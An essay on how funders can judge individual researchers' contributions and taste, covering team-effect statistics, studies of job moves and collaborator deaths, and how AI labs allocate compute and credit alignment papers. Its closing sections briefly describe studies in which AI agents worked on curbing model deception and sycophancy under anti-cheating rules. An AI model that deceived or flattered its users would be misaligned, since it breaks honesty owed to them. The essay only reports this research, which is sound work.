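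In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, the lasting factor explained about a quarter of the variation in impact. It also explained about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and momentum explained the rest. The one-fifth estimate is uncertain because records were missing for more than two years, and it rose to 35% or even 100% when Ibrahim and Zaki left out the affected period. They interpret the lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and position on the platform.

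A funder can use their results to judge how long a record needs to be. They split each programmer's projects into two random halves and compared the average impact of the halves. The correlation was 0.29 among programmers with at least three projects and 0.53 among those with at least ten, though a researcher may need a decade to finish ten projects.

### What has to be true for the estimates to work

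Both *Q* and Bonhomme's model treat ability as constant, although Bonhomme used no more than five years of data at a time to make this assumption more plausible. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) challenges a constant *Q* with a model in which people have periods when their work does unusually well. A career average would then overrate a researcher whose best period is over and underrate one whose best period has just begun. Taste may also improve as people learn from mentors and mistakes.

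Bonhomme also assumes that nobody joins a team because they know its project is going unusually well or badly. Research managers break this assumption when they use early results to decide who works on what. Suppose the research director in the invented lab moves Dufour to projects with promising pilot experiments and sends Castro to rescue the ones in trouble. Dufour's teams will do better than Castro's, and the estimates will favour Dufour even if Castro saves half of the failing projects.

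The assumption is especially a problem for measuring taste. A researcher who looks at five early projects and joins the most promising one has shown good judgement, and a funder would want to know about it. If a manager made the choice, the judgement was the manager's, but the published record looks the same.

Bonhomme's model also leaves out what a team shares, such as equipment, private data or experience working together, and the analysis of patents did not use data on inventors' employers. Everyone in a lab with plenty of computing power may therefore seem more able than equally good people elsewhere. A statistician needs data on people who change labs to separate a researcher's ability from the lab's effect.

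Even a perfect estimate of someone's effect on citations or journal quality would combine everything that person does for a paper. A programmer who makes every experiment run twice as fast could have the same individual effect as a colleague who always knows which experiment to run. A person-based funder should care about the difference between them, though an employer building a team may not.

### A lab paper with fifty authors

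Ahmadpoor and Jones studied teams of up to eight, and the economists Bonhomme studied wrote in groups of up to three. Large AI labs publish some of their most important work with far longer author lists.

For a paper with fifty authors, a statistician has one result from which to estimate fifty contributions. Estimating each person's contribution separately would take at least fifty results from suitably different combinations of those people, and a lab may publish only a few such papers a year. If two colleagues appeared on exactly the same papers, the statistician could not separate their contributions.

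Suppose the lab did publish enough. Suppose also that Ahmadpoor and Jones's formula, with ρ at −1, still holds for a team of 50, and that 49 of the authors have an index of 5. If the fiftieth author's index is 10 instead of 5, the paper's expected impact is 1% higher, and if it is 1, the expected impact is 7% lower. If luck varied as much as it does among physics papers, it would typically multiply or divide a paper's citations by about 2.6. The lab would then need about 9,000 papers with the outstanding author, and a good estimate of their expected impact without that author, before chance variation in the average was as small as the author's 1% effect.

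The calculation wrongly treats all fifty authors as equals. One of them may have made the decision on which the whole project depended, and the loss from removing that person could have been far more than 1%. But the formula includes only the authors' names and past results, so it would give that decision no more weight than a week of data cleaning.

The smaller papers that some of the fifty also write are therefore the best statistical evidence about them. Papers with two to four authors, in changing combinations, could make it possible to estimate individual effects as Bonhomme does. But these estimates would favour people who have time for side projects. Someone who spent three years making the main decisions on the large project might have no small papers.

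### Assigning people to teams at random

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by deciding who works with whom. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first tested participants' individual skills, then randomly assigned each participant to several teams. They used the test results to predict how well each team would do, and looked for people whose teams kept doing better than predicted.

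Random assignment prevents strong people from seeking each other out and stops anyone from joining a team because its project already looks promising. It also guarantees that people work with different partners, so each person's effect can be separated from their partners'. All participants do the same tasks under the same conditions, so no team has a better laboratory.

Weidmann and Deming found that some people consistently raised their teams' performance. These "team players" scored higher than other participants on a test of social intelligence, but did not differ in IQ, education, personality or gender. A combined measure of social intelligence and the team-player effect, which they called social skill, improved team performance about as much as IQ did. They also found some evidence that team players made their teammates try harder. Neither an author list nor a solo record would show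 this kind of contribution.

The tasks were very different from research. Weidmann and Deming's *Supplement to "Team Players"* lists Optimization, Memory and Shapes, with a fourth, Cryptography, as a check. The experimenters chose the tasks, which had to suit both individuals and groups. The experiment shows how to isolate a person's contribution, but it doesn't measure research taste, because no participant had to decide whether a question deserved two years of work.

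A later experiment studied decisions a little closer to those a lead researcher makes. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned managers to several teams and adjusted for everyone's skills. Skill in making economic decisions strongly predicted how well a manager's teams did, while demographic characteristics did not. Using LinkedIn, they also found that people who had managed well in the laboratory were more likely to win promotions at work. In a large retail company, store managers' skills predicted their stores' sales. A short experiment can therefore reveal something lasting about people that matters outside the laboratory, at least for managers.

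In an earlier version of the study, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) found that people who put themselves forward to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. This is a warning for funders who rely on applications, because researchers who apply for grants also put themselves forward, though nobody has shown that they are overconfident in the same way.

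Random assignment would be hard to carry out in real research. Bonhomme's estimates for economists suggest that a researcher would need six or seven two-person projects, each with a new partner chosen at random, before half of the variation in researchers' average results reflected their own ability. If each project takes a year, few researchers would agree to spend six or seven years this way.

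## Does a researcher's success survive a change of team?

Portability is the degree to which someone's performance continues after a change of team or employer. Few researchers would agree to have their colleagues assigned at random, so economists study portability using job moves and early deaths. A move gives the same researcher a different team, while a death removes one person from a team that otherwise stays the same. Portability matters to person-based funders because a grant may take a researcher away from the people and equipment behind the record that attracted the funder.

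A researcher's move and a colleague's death provide evidence about different things. If Dufour left the invented AI lab and kept having good ideas elsewhere, the lab can't have been the main source of Dufour's good ideas. If Castro died and Dufour's work then got worse, Dufour probably relied on Castro, but this wouldn't show how well Castro would have done in another lab.

Moves are flawed evidence because people choose them. Someone may leave just as an idea is about to produce results and take it with them, or leave because the ideas have run out. Employers also recruit people on the rise and dismiss people who disappoint them. A change in a researcher's output after a move therefore reflects both the new team and whatever prompted the move. A sudden death, by contrast, rarely has anything to do with how the work was going. Economists can compare the surviving collaborators with similar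 people whose collaborators lived, and check that both groups' output was following the same trend before the death.

### Separating inventors from firms

Patents name both the inventors and the owner, which is usually their employer, so economists can follow inventors from one firm to the next. They use a method that Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis applied to French wages in 1999. It compares firms through the people who move between them, then uses that comparison to assess the people who stay. *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2017) explains the method with an example of three inventors and two firms.

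| Inventor | Patents at firm X | Patents at firm Y | Estimated inventor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Never worked there | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | Never worked there | 3 | 1 |

B produces two more patents at Y than at X, and the method attributes the difference to Y. Subtracting two from C's three patents leaves C with an effect of 1, so A ranks above C despite having fewer patents. But if B did better at Y only because B had become more experienced, the two firms would be equally good and C would rank above A. Real studies adjust for experience and use thousands of movers, but their estimates for people who never moved still depend on those who did.

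With many inventors and firms, the model is

output = inventor effect + firm effect + other measured factors + chance,

and the share of the variation that comes from inventors is

Cov(output, inventor effect) / Var(output).

The firms' share is calculated from the firm effect instead. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to 37 years of US patents. The data covered over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. Differences between inventors explained 5 to 10 times as much of the variation in inventors' output as differences between firms did.

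This is the best evidence that success is portable, although less so just after a move. The 2017 draft of the study compared inventors' past output with their output in the next year in which they filed a patent. Among those who stayed at one firm, an inventor with a 10% better record went on to produce about 4% more. Just after a move, the same 10% difference predicted only about 1% more output, but by the following patenting year it predicted about 3% more. A funder who judged a newly independent researcher on the first year's results could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

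In the draft, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues also found that how much inventors mattered relative to firms depended on the field. Inventors mattered nearly 17 times as much as firms in computers and information technology, but only six times as much in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, where they note that skills are often tied to a firm's laboratories and equipment. In this respect, AI research that needs a large computing cluster may now be more like drug development than like the software of earlier decades.

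These figures probably overstate portability. The data show a move only when an inventor patents for a second firm, so someone who changes jobs and never patents again doesn't count as a mover. A funder would most want to know about these failures. Inventors may also take colleagues with them, in which case some of what looks like personal ability belongs to the group.

Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that talented inventors tend to join firms that employ other talented inventors but have weak firm effects. Part of this pattern could come from estimation error. In the example, any error that makes firm Y look better also makes C look worse, just as errors in Bonhomme's team estimates made strong people appear to work with weak ones.

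### Who decides whether to explore

An inventor can produce many patents without having much say over their direction, so Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, looked at what inventors worked on as well as how much they produced. They followed 204,678 inventors at 5,722 US firms from 1970 to 2003. They classed a patent as exploratory if at least 60% of its citations were to knowledge new to the firm, and as exploitative if at least 60% were to knowledge the firm already had.

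| What the study measured | Variation due to inventors | Variation due to firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 28% | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| Citations per patent | 27% | 3.1% | 8.6 |
| Share of patents that were exploitative | 33% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Share of patents that were exploratory | 32% | 24% | 1.3 |

Inventors explain roughly the same share of the variation in every row. The ratio falls because firms matter five to eight times as much for the direction of the work as for its quantity or impact. An inventor who leaves an adventurous firm is therefore likely to stay productive but may not stay adventurous.

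This evidence bears more directly on research taste than any other evidence from moves, because choosing between new and familiar ground is part of choosing a problem. Liu et al. suggest that team members combine their different knowledge into new ideas, and that groups are better than individuals at deciding which ideas to keep. People tend to judge their own ideas badly. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like one inventor's good judgement belongs to colleagues who talked that inventor out of other projects.

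But an inventor with poor taste can still explore, following one dead end after another, and one with excellent taste may see that the most valuable project is to refine something the firm already sells. The study measures who influences the direction of the work, but it doesn't show whether that direction was good.

The measure also exaggerates the role of firms. Liu and colleagues define existing knowledge as the firm's own patents and the patents it has recently cited. If an inventor moved from a large battery company to a start-up with no battery patents and filed the same kind of patent at both, the patent would count as exploitative at the first and exploratory at the second. The firm would appear to have changed the inventor's direction even though the inventor was doing the same kind of work.

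Luck, on the other hand, makes inventors look more important than they are, as it did in Bonhomme's uncorrected estimates. When Liu and colleagues used a measure of fit that penalises the number of effects estimated, the ratio for the number of patents fell from 6.3 to 4.4. The same calculation for exploration gives about 1.2, so the contrast between quantity and direction remains.

They also tested whether inventors' choice of employer distorted the results. Allowing for unusually good or bad matches between an inventor and a firm explained little more of the variation, and the ratios were about the same whether inventors moved to similar firms or very different ones. These tests don't rule out timing problems, because an inventor who moved just before their work improved might have improved at any firm.

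In the 1990s and early 2000s, courts in five US states adopted a doctrine that can stop employees who know a firm's trade secrets from joining another firm. After the rulings, the inventor-to-firm ratio for exploration in these states fell from 1.27 to 0.64, while the ratios for quantity and impact did not change significantly. Inventors who can't easily leave may have less power to insist on their own ideas. If so, a researcher's past choice of problems reflects bargaining power as well as taste, and someone who worked on dull projects for a powerful employer may have argued for better ones. This evidence is fairly weak, however. The drop is only marginally significant, and Liu and colleagues compared the same states before and after the rulings, so other changes in those years could have caused it.

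### When a collaborator dies

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matches. The two groups followed similar paths until the deaths and then diverged. Eight years later, the citation-weighted patent output of the deceased inventors' co-inventors was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4% lower, or about $7,000 a year.

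This effect is large given that the relationships were often distant. The typical survivor had shared only one patent with the person who died, and their last joint application was six years old on average. Losing an entire close team could have a much larger effect.

The loss came mainly from the end of the partnership. Survivors applied for about 9% fewer patents on average after the death, but only about 3% fewer if joint patents with the dead inventor are left out. Colleagues at the same firm who had never patented with that inventor lost nothing, so a general disruption of the firm can't be the cause. Survivors of longer partnerships lost more, with each additional year between a pair's first and last joint patents associated with a further fall of about $1,100 in the survivor's yearly earnings.

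Jaravel and colleagues call what disappears team-specific capital, meaning the skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. Their results suggest that partners build this capital by working together, rather than having it from the start because they suit each other. A funder who moves one member of a successful pair to a new team therefore can't expect an equally able new partner to restore it at once.

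Survivors also lost more when the dead inventor had been a high earner, while those who had earned more than their dead partner showed no clear loss. If earnings roughly reflect ability, weaker researchers depend more on stronger partners than the reverse. If Ekman and Brandt stopped working together, Brandt might do much worse, while Ekman, who leads the invented team, might do as well as before.

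*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller loss in Germany. After 845 unexpected deaths of inventors, surviving collaborators' yearly patents fell by about 2%, a third of the US effect over the same period. Survivors at the dead inventor's workplace had no loss, while those working elsewhere produced about 5% fewer patents. Poege and colleagues argue that an employer who needs to fill the gap gives the remaining collaborators more resources and better conditions. Consistent with this, survivors at the same workplace were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

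A strong employer can therefore hide how much someone depended on a colleague. If Castro left and the research director gave Dufour more computing power to compensate, Dufour's papers might be as good as before. An outsider would conclude that Dufour had never needed Castro, though Dufour might have struggled without the extra computing power.

The German results also complicate the evidence from moves. In about 60% of the cases where the two inventors worked in different places, they had once shared a workplace. The survivors still suffered when the former colleague died, so a partnership can remain valuable after one partner leaves. Someone who does well at a new lab may still be getting advice from colleagues at the old one.

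### The death of a star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied what happens when a field loses a major source of ideas. They examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and 5,267 of their co-authors at US medical schools. After the deaths, the co-authors' publications, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Most co-authors had no current project with the scientist who died, and on average they had last published together nine years earlier. Even counting only papers written without that scientist, their output fell by about 5%.

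Azoulay and colleagues considered whether the stars had mattered because of their connections. Co-authors did not lose more than others if their star had sat on grant review panels, and neither did the stars' former trainees. Co-authors who worked on the most similar problems did lose more, whether or not they were at the same institution. Co-authors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more, though the evidence for this was weaker. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been supplying ideas, but they call the case circumstantial and can't rule out every kind of influence, such as favours from journal editors.

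If they are right, someone's judgement can improve papers that don't carry their name. A star may have suggested a question over lunch or warned a former co-author away from a bad one. Estimates of individual effects based on shared papers would miss this help. But the results would look much the same if the stars had offered technical knowledge instead of taste, since losing either would hurt their co-authors.

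Science doesn't necessarily suffer when a star's death makes collaborators less productive. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study of 452 deaths by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that collaborators published far fewer articles in the dead scientist's area, but articles by other scientists increased by 8.6%. These articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and often came from people new to the area. This may mean that a star's taste shapes a whole field, encouraging some lines of work and discouraging others that turn out to be just as good. A funder who looked only at the star's successful collaborators would miss the ideas that were delayed.

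### Moving alone or with colleagues

The best-known study of portability, Groysberg and Nanda's *Can They Take it With Them?* (2004), followed research analysts at Wall Street investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Like researchers, analysts build personal reputations while relying on colleagues and on their employer's resources. Star analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years, even though they had seemed especially likely to succeed independently of an employer.

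In the published version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, performance declined most among analysts who moved alone or to weaker firms. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms did worse for only two years, and those who moved with teammates or to a stronger firm had no significant decline.

We should expect some decline after any exceptional run, because stars owe part of their success to luck. Luck alone doesn't explain why analysts who brought colleagues avoided the decline. But a bank may allow only its most valued recruits to bring a team, so those analysts could have been better to begin with. A researcher who leaves a large AI lab to work independently loses colleagues, private code and computing power, so the closest comparison is an analyst who moves alone to a weaker firm.

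Scientists seem to depend on their teams in a similar way. *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?* (Mindruta, 2024) describes a study of 555 inventions at a US university with a renowned medical school. The study modelled how scientists choose collaborators, then estimated how much research impact a project would lose if the next-best match replaced either the star or the rest of the team. The star was harder to replace in 14.3% of collaborations and the team in 9.5%. In the remaining three quarters, neither contributed clearly more than the other.

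Mindruta concludes that institutions hiring a star should try to bring the team as well. The replacements were hypothetical, though, and the sample had only 30 stars. The results also depend on the model's assumption that observed partnerships show who works well with whom, but some scientists may have teamed up because their offices were on the same corridor.

### The same people in smaller teams

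A researcher can also change teams without changing jobs. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one, which citation counts can't do. Their measure of disruption is

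*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, *D* is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A paper that completely replaces its sources in later citations has a *D* of 1, and one that later authors always cite together with its sources has a *D* of −1.

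Papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Solo papers were 72% more likely than average to be among the most disruptive 5%, while papers with ten authors were 72% less likely. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to produce a highly cited paper. So a funder who looks for citations will tend to find people from large teams, and one who looks for new directions will tend to find people from small ones.

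Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author. The same person tended to do less disruptive work in a larger team, so the difference isn't mainly due to cautious people preferring large teams. Like Xu and colleagues' results on lead roles, this suggests that originality isn't a fixed trait. However, the idea could determine the team size, because researchers partly choose how large their teams are, and a strange idea may attract fewer collaborators than a safe extension of a popular result.

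Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern. Researchers in both fields publish much of their best work at conferences, and the database covered only journals, so the results are a poor guide to AI research. Disruption also differs from value, since a paper that solves a known problem may have a low disruption score.

Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that teams feel bound to do what they proposed. The second explanation would support giving researchers freedom to change direction, as person-based funders do. But agencies may also have chosen teams whose work was already conventional, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

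### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between people can be large and lasting even when everyone depends on colleagues. Inventors can matter 5 to 10 times as much as firms even if losing one occasional partner can cut their output by 15%, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose five inventors would produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 patents over a decade. If each loses a partner and produces 15% less, their totals become 1.7, 3.4, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.5. The best inventor still produces five times as much as the weakest, and their order hasn't changed.

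A funder choosing among many candidates cares mostly about those differences, and the patent studies are encouraging. The studies of deaths and analysts are more useful to a funder who has already chosen someone and is deciding whether to pay for a move, because that funder cares about the loss. These studies suggest asking which colleagues would come along and what the new employer would provide.

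The settings also differ. A large company can replace a missing colleague or promote the survivor, which may be why the German inventors who stayed with the same employer lost nothing. When an academic loses a colleague who was a rare source of ideas, the employer can't supply another. Analysts who move to a weaker bank lose both colleagues and resources, so their performance should fall more than that of a survivor who loses only one partner.

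The type of outcome measured matters most for judging research taste. Evidence that success is portable comes mainly from patent counts and citations, which depend on skill, effort and persistence as well as judgement. Whether people explore new ground depends nearly as much on the firm as on the person, and it varies with team size even for the same author. A good record is therefore better evidence that a researcher will keep producing than that they will keep choosing the same kind of problem.

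Even a researcher who keeps choosing the same kind of problem after changing teams may not be choosing well. Testing whether taste carries over to a new team would require dated records of the researcher's proposals from before and after the move, like the records that could test senior authors' taste.

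## Who makes the research decisions in an AI lab's alignment work?

Every month or two, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 research projects in a spreadsheet, which gives the lab a regular record of the projects they consider promising. Chen described the process in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). OpenAI has a research staff of about 500, and the ranking influences which projects get the computing power they need to run large experiments.

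An alignment paper from an AI lab may exist because the lab's leaders wanted it, or because a researcher persuaded sceptical leaders to support the idea. A funder considering one of the authors would want to know which, but the paper rarely shows it.

### How OpenAI divides its computing power

Mark Chen says that he and Pachocki try to understand each project as deeply as they can. Spending half an hour on each of about 300 projects would take 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, so they probably rely on other people's summaries for most of them. Chen finds it hardest to tell people that OpenAI can't fund their project right now. Some researchers try to get around the official allocation with "backroom deals" for GPUs, the chips that run AI training, so persuasiveness and friendships may affect which ideas are tested. This matters a lot for early-stage research, because OpenAI uses more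 computing power for exploration than for training the models it releases.

Six months later, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen described a more layered system. One group of researchers works on pre-training, which gives models general knowledge, and another works on reinforcement learning, which teaches them to reason. The rest work on alignment and post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Each group concentrates on about three to five large bets, to which the leadership assigns big blocks of computing power. Managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in, so an alignment researcher whose idea isn't one of the large bets needs a manager who believes in it.

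Mark Chen says that researchers with strong evidence have also changed the leaders' minds, and that many projects nobody was directing became core parts of OpenAI's plans. Changing a leader's mind or starting such a project is better evidence of a researcher's taste than carrying out a manager's favourite project well. But many managers at OpenAI did excellent research themselves, so their staff take their enthusiasms seriously, and a researcher may adopt a manager's idea without noticing where it came from.

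The table follows an alignment project through a lab. The rows on large bets and computing power are based on Mark Chen's descriptions of OpenAI, and the others describe common practice.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a reader of the paper can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lab's large bets | Research leaders, sometimes after a researcher persuades them | Almost nothing |
| Propose the project | A researcher or team lead | The authors' names, usually without the proposer |
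| Grant computing power | Leaders for large bets, managers from their flexible pools | Perhaps the size of the experiments |
| Design and run the experiments | Researchers and engineers, increasingly with AI agents | The versions that worked |
| Continue or stop | The team lead, a manager, or leaders at the next ranking | Nothing, if the project stops |
| Publish | The authors and the lab's reviewers | The paper |

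The work in the experiments row takes more judgement than it seems to. In a16z's 2025 interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Mark Chen and Pachocki describe software bugs that survive for months and invalidate experiments without anyone knowing. Finding one can be a breakthrough for a whole research programme. An engineer who suspects the code while everyone else is starting to doubt the idea is judging what the results mean, but a contribution statement would probably list that engineer under software.

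### Can a lab tell whether its leaders choose well?

If Mark Chen and Pachocki rank 300 projects six to twelve times a year, they make 1,800 to 3,600 judgements annually, though many concern the same projects. Most researchers choose perhaps a dozen problems in a decade. Comparing OpenAI's old rankings with later results could therefore provide unusually good evidence about Chen and Pachocki's taste.

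It is hard to judge the leaders' ranking by the projects' results because the ranking affects those results. Suppose all 300 projects are equally promising and the leaders rank them at random. Projects in the top half get plenty of computing power and succeed 50% of the time, while the others get little and succeed 10% of the time. The top half succeeds five times as often, which makes the leaders look skilled at choosing projects. To find out whether they had chosen well, the lab would have to give full support to some projects they had ranked low. Managers may do this by accident when they use the flexible pools to back projects the leaders didn't think highly of, but they pick those projects because they expect them to succeed.

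Labs also find it hard to judge individual researchers. Mark Chen says it usually takes six months to a year of working with people to see who has the strongest trajectory, and that nobody can tell reliably before they arrive. Experienced managers judge researchers partly by whether they would have had the same ideas themselves. A glowing reference from such a manager may mean that the researcher has good taste, or only that the two agree. An outside funder usually observes a researcher for much less than six months and may be relying on this kind of reference.

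He adds that some of OpenAI's best researchers have a huge number of ideas, many of them bad, and then produce something phenomenal just as people begin to doubt them. A manager would underrate such a person from the bad months alone, while a funder who saw only the published successes would overestimate how often their ideas work.

### Different accounts of the same bet

OpenAI's best-known research bet of recent years was on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It released the first, o1, in 2024. In the 2025 interview, Mark Chen said "we" had made the bet more than two years earlier, when it was very unpopular because existing methods were working well. In 2026 he credited Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and many others who had conviction, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. The introduction to Core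 Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) instead connects the work with Jerry Tworek, who had been on the project since it was code-named Q* and had just left OpenAI.

These accounts are compatible, since one person can argue for an idea, another can make it work and a third can protect its computing power. But a funder who heard only one interview would credit a different person depending on the interview. None of the accounts covers how many other unpopular bets these people supported.

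### What never leaves the lab

OpenAI's leaders publicly discussed the decision to drop its video product Sora in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Customers notice when a product disappears, but a lab can end a research project without outsiders learning that it existed or why it ended. Mark Chen says that failed bets still produce valuable write-ups, though a lab has little reason to release them and may have commercial or security reasons not to.

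Refused requests for computing power are even harder to interpret than failures. Suppose two researchers have each published three successful papers. One proposed four projects and the other proposed twenty, so their success rates appear to be 75% and 15%. But if the lab refused computing power for twelve of the twenty, the second researcher succeeded in three of the eight projects that it ran, or 38%. The twelve refused projects could have been bad ideas or good ones that didn't suit the lab's priorities, and a funder couldn't tell which even from a complete list of proposals.

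Labs can also move computing power between projects for reasons unrelated to anyone's ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a rare example with numbers. On 7 August, the company restricted work on a model called Astra after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power that reinforcement learning projects used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount they used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers who happened to work on other models probably gained computing power, while those who depended on Astra lost it. If the restriction had lasted a year, the resulting gap between the two groups might have looked like a difference in ability.

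### Author lists on alignment papers

Contribution statements could fill some of these gaps, as the detailed footnote to the Transformer paper did. Two recent alignment papers from Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, show how little a reader may get instead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report on AI agents that worked on an open alignment problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied similar agents to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. (Their first author is Chen Yueh-Han, not OpenAI's Mark Chen.)

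For comparison, the table also includes three of the papers that Chen and colleagues cite: *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

| Paper | Lab | Authors | Clues to who led | What the author list leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* | Anthropic | 46 | Samuel Bowman is first and Jared Kaplan last | What the chief executive, Dario Amodei, contributed from the middle of the list |
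| *Monitoring Monitorability* | OpenAI | 12 | Melody Guan is first and Bowen Baker last | Whether Pachocki, next to last, shaped the study or mainly supported it |
| *Consistency Training* | Google DeepMind | 5 | Alex Irpan is first and Rohin Shah last | Who proposed the method |
| Wen and colleagues | Anthropic | 5 | The first two have stars and Jan Leike is last | What the stars mean, and who chose the problem |
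| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic and UC Berkeley | 3 | Chen is first and handles correspondence | Who chose the ten behaviours and how to measure them |

Neither agent paper identifies in its main text who had the idea. Wen and colleagues write, without giving names, that two authors spent seven days tuning earlier methods and that the agents succeeded in many directions "the authors had expected to fail". A funder would want to know whether all five expected failure, or whether one disagreed and was right.

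The overlap between the two papers makes the problem worse. Both papers list Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner as authors, so comparing the papers can't separate their contributions. Liang Qiu has a star on the earlier paper but appears in the later one only among ten people thanked for feedback. In both studies, agents work in parallel and share their findings through a forum. If Qiu thought of that design, readers couldn't tell from the later paper's author list.

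Both projects also have links to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pairs outside researchers with mentors at the company. Fellows are the kind of people a funder might support next, but a mentor may have chosen their research question.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

If a team breaks up and its members take up the same questions elsewhere, those questions probably belonged to them more than to the lab. In July 2023, as Fortune (2023) recounts, Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a project at OpenAI on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever founded a new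 company, Safe Superintelligence.

One of the team's questions was whether a strong AI model can learn to do a task well from a weaker model that makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. Leike, Sutskever, Kirchner and others published the team's paper on this in December 2023. The Anthropic study by Wen and colleagues addresses the same question and uses the 2023 method as a baseline. Its last two authors are Kirchner and Leike. In both Anthropic papers, the researchers also pursue another of the old team's goals, AI systems that do alignment research.

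The research direction may only appear to have followed its people. Anthropic was already studying how to supervise more capable models in 2022, as the 46-author paper shows, so Leike may have chosen an employer that shared his interest. OpenAI kept the idea of automated alignment research, writing in its September report that the automated researcher it hopes to build could also work on alignment. And since the 2023 paper was public, Wen could have become interested in it without Leike's influence.

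This is only part of one case, because it follows two members of a larger team. A proper test would follow everyone who left and everyone who stayed, and check how often each returned to the old questions. It would also need a comparison group of Anthropic researchers who had never worked at OpenAI, since some of them might have taken up the same subject anyway. The patent evidence suggests the result would be mixed, because in that data firms mattered nearly as much as inventors for whether work explored new ground.

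### When AI agents choose the method

Chen and colleagues defined the task and gave their agents a lot of freedom within it. The three researchers chose the ten behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). They also chose the tests for each behaviour, the small models to improve and the rules against cheating. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

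For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This doesn't show that the agents had better judgement. Their winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, against about four human ideas per behaviour. Suppose an agent's proposal has a 2% chance of reaching some high score and a researcher's has a 10% chance. If the proposals are independent, the best of 150 from agents will reach it 95% of the time and the best of four from people 34% of the time. The agents would do better even though each of their ideas was less likely to work. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether such problems require taste or just diversity.

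The two Anthropic studies reached different conclusions about how much human direction helps. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents did much better when each started with a different broad direction. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found no clear difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

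Newer agents may need less guidance, since Wen and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude. But the tasks also differed, and Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs specific proposals. The vague directions seem to have helped more by keeping the agents apart than by being right, because Wen and colleagues had expected many of the directions to fail. Whoever wrote the directions deserves credit for the result, but it's weak evidence that this person can tell which ideas will work.

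Some of the credit also belongs to people outside both projects. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a paper from 2023. In a single test, leaving out the initial survey of earlier research cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. The agents also share findings with each other, so it would be hard to decide which of them had the winning idea.

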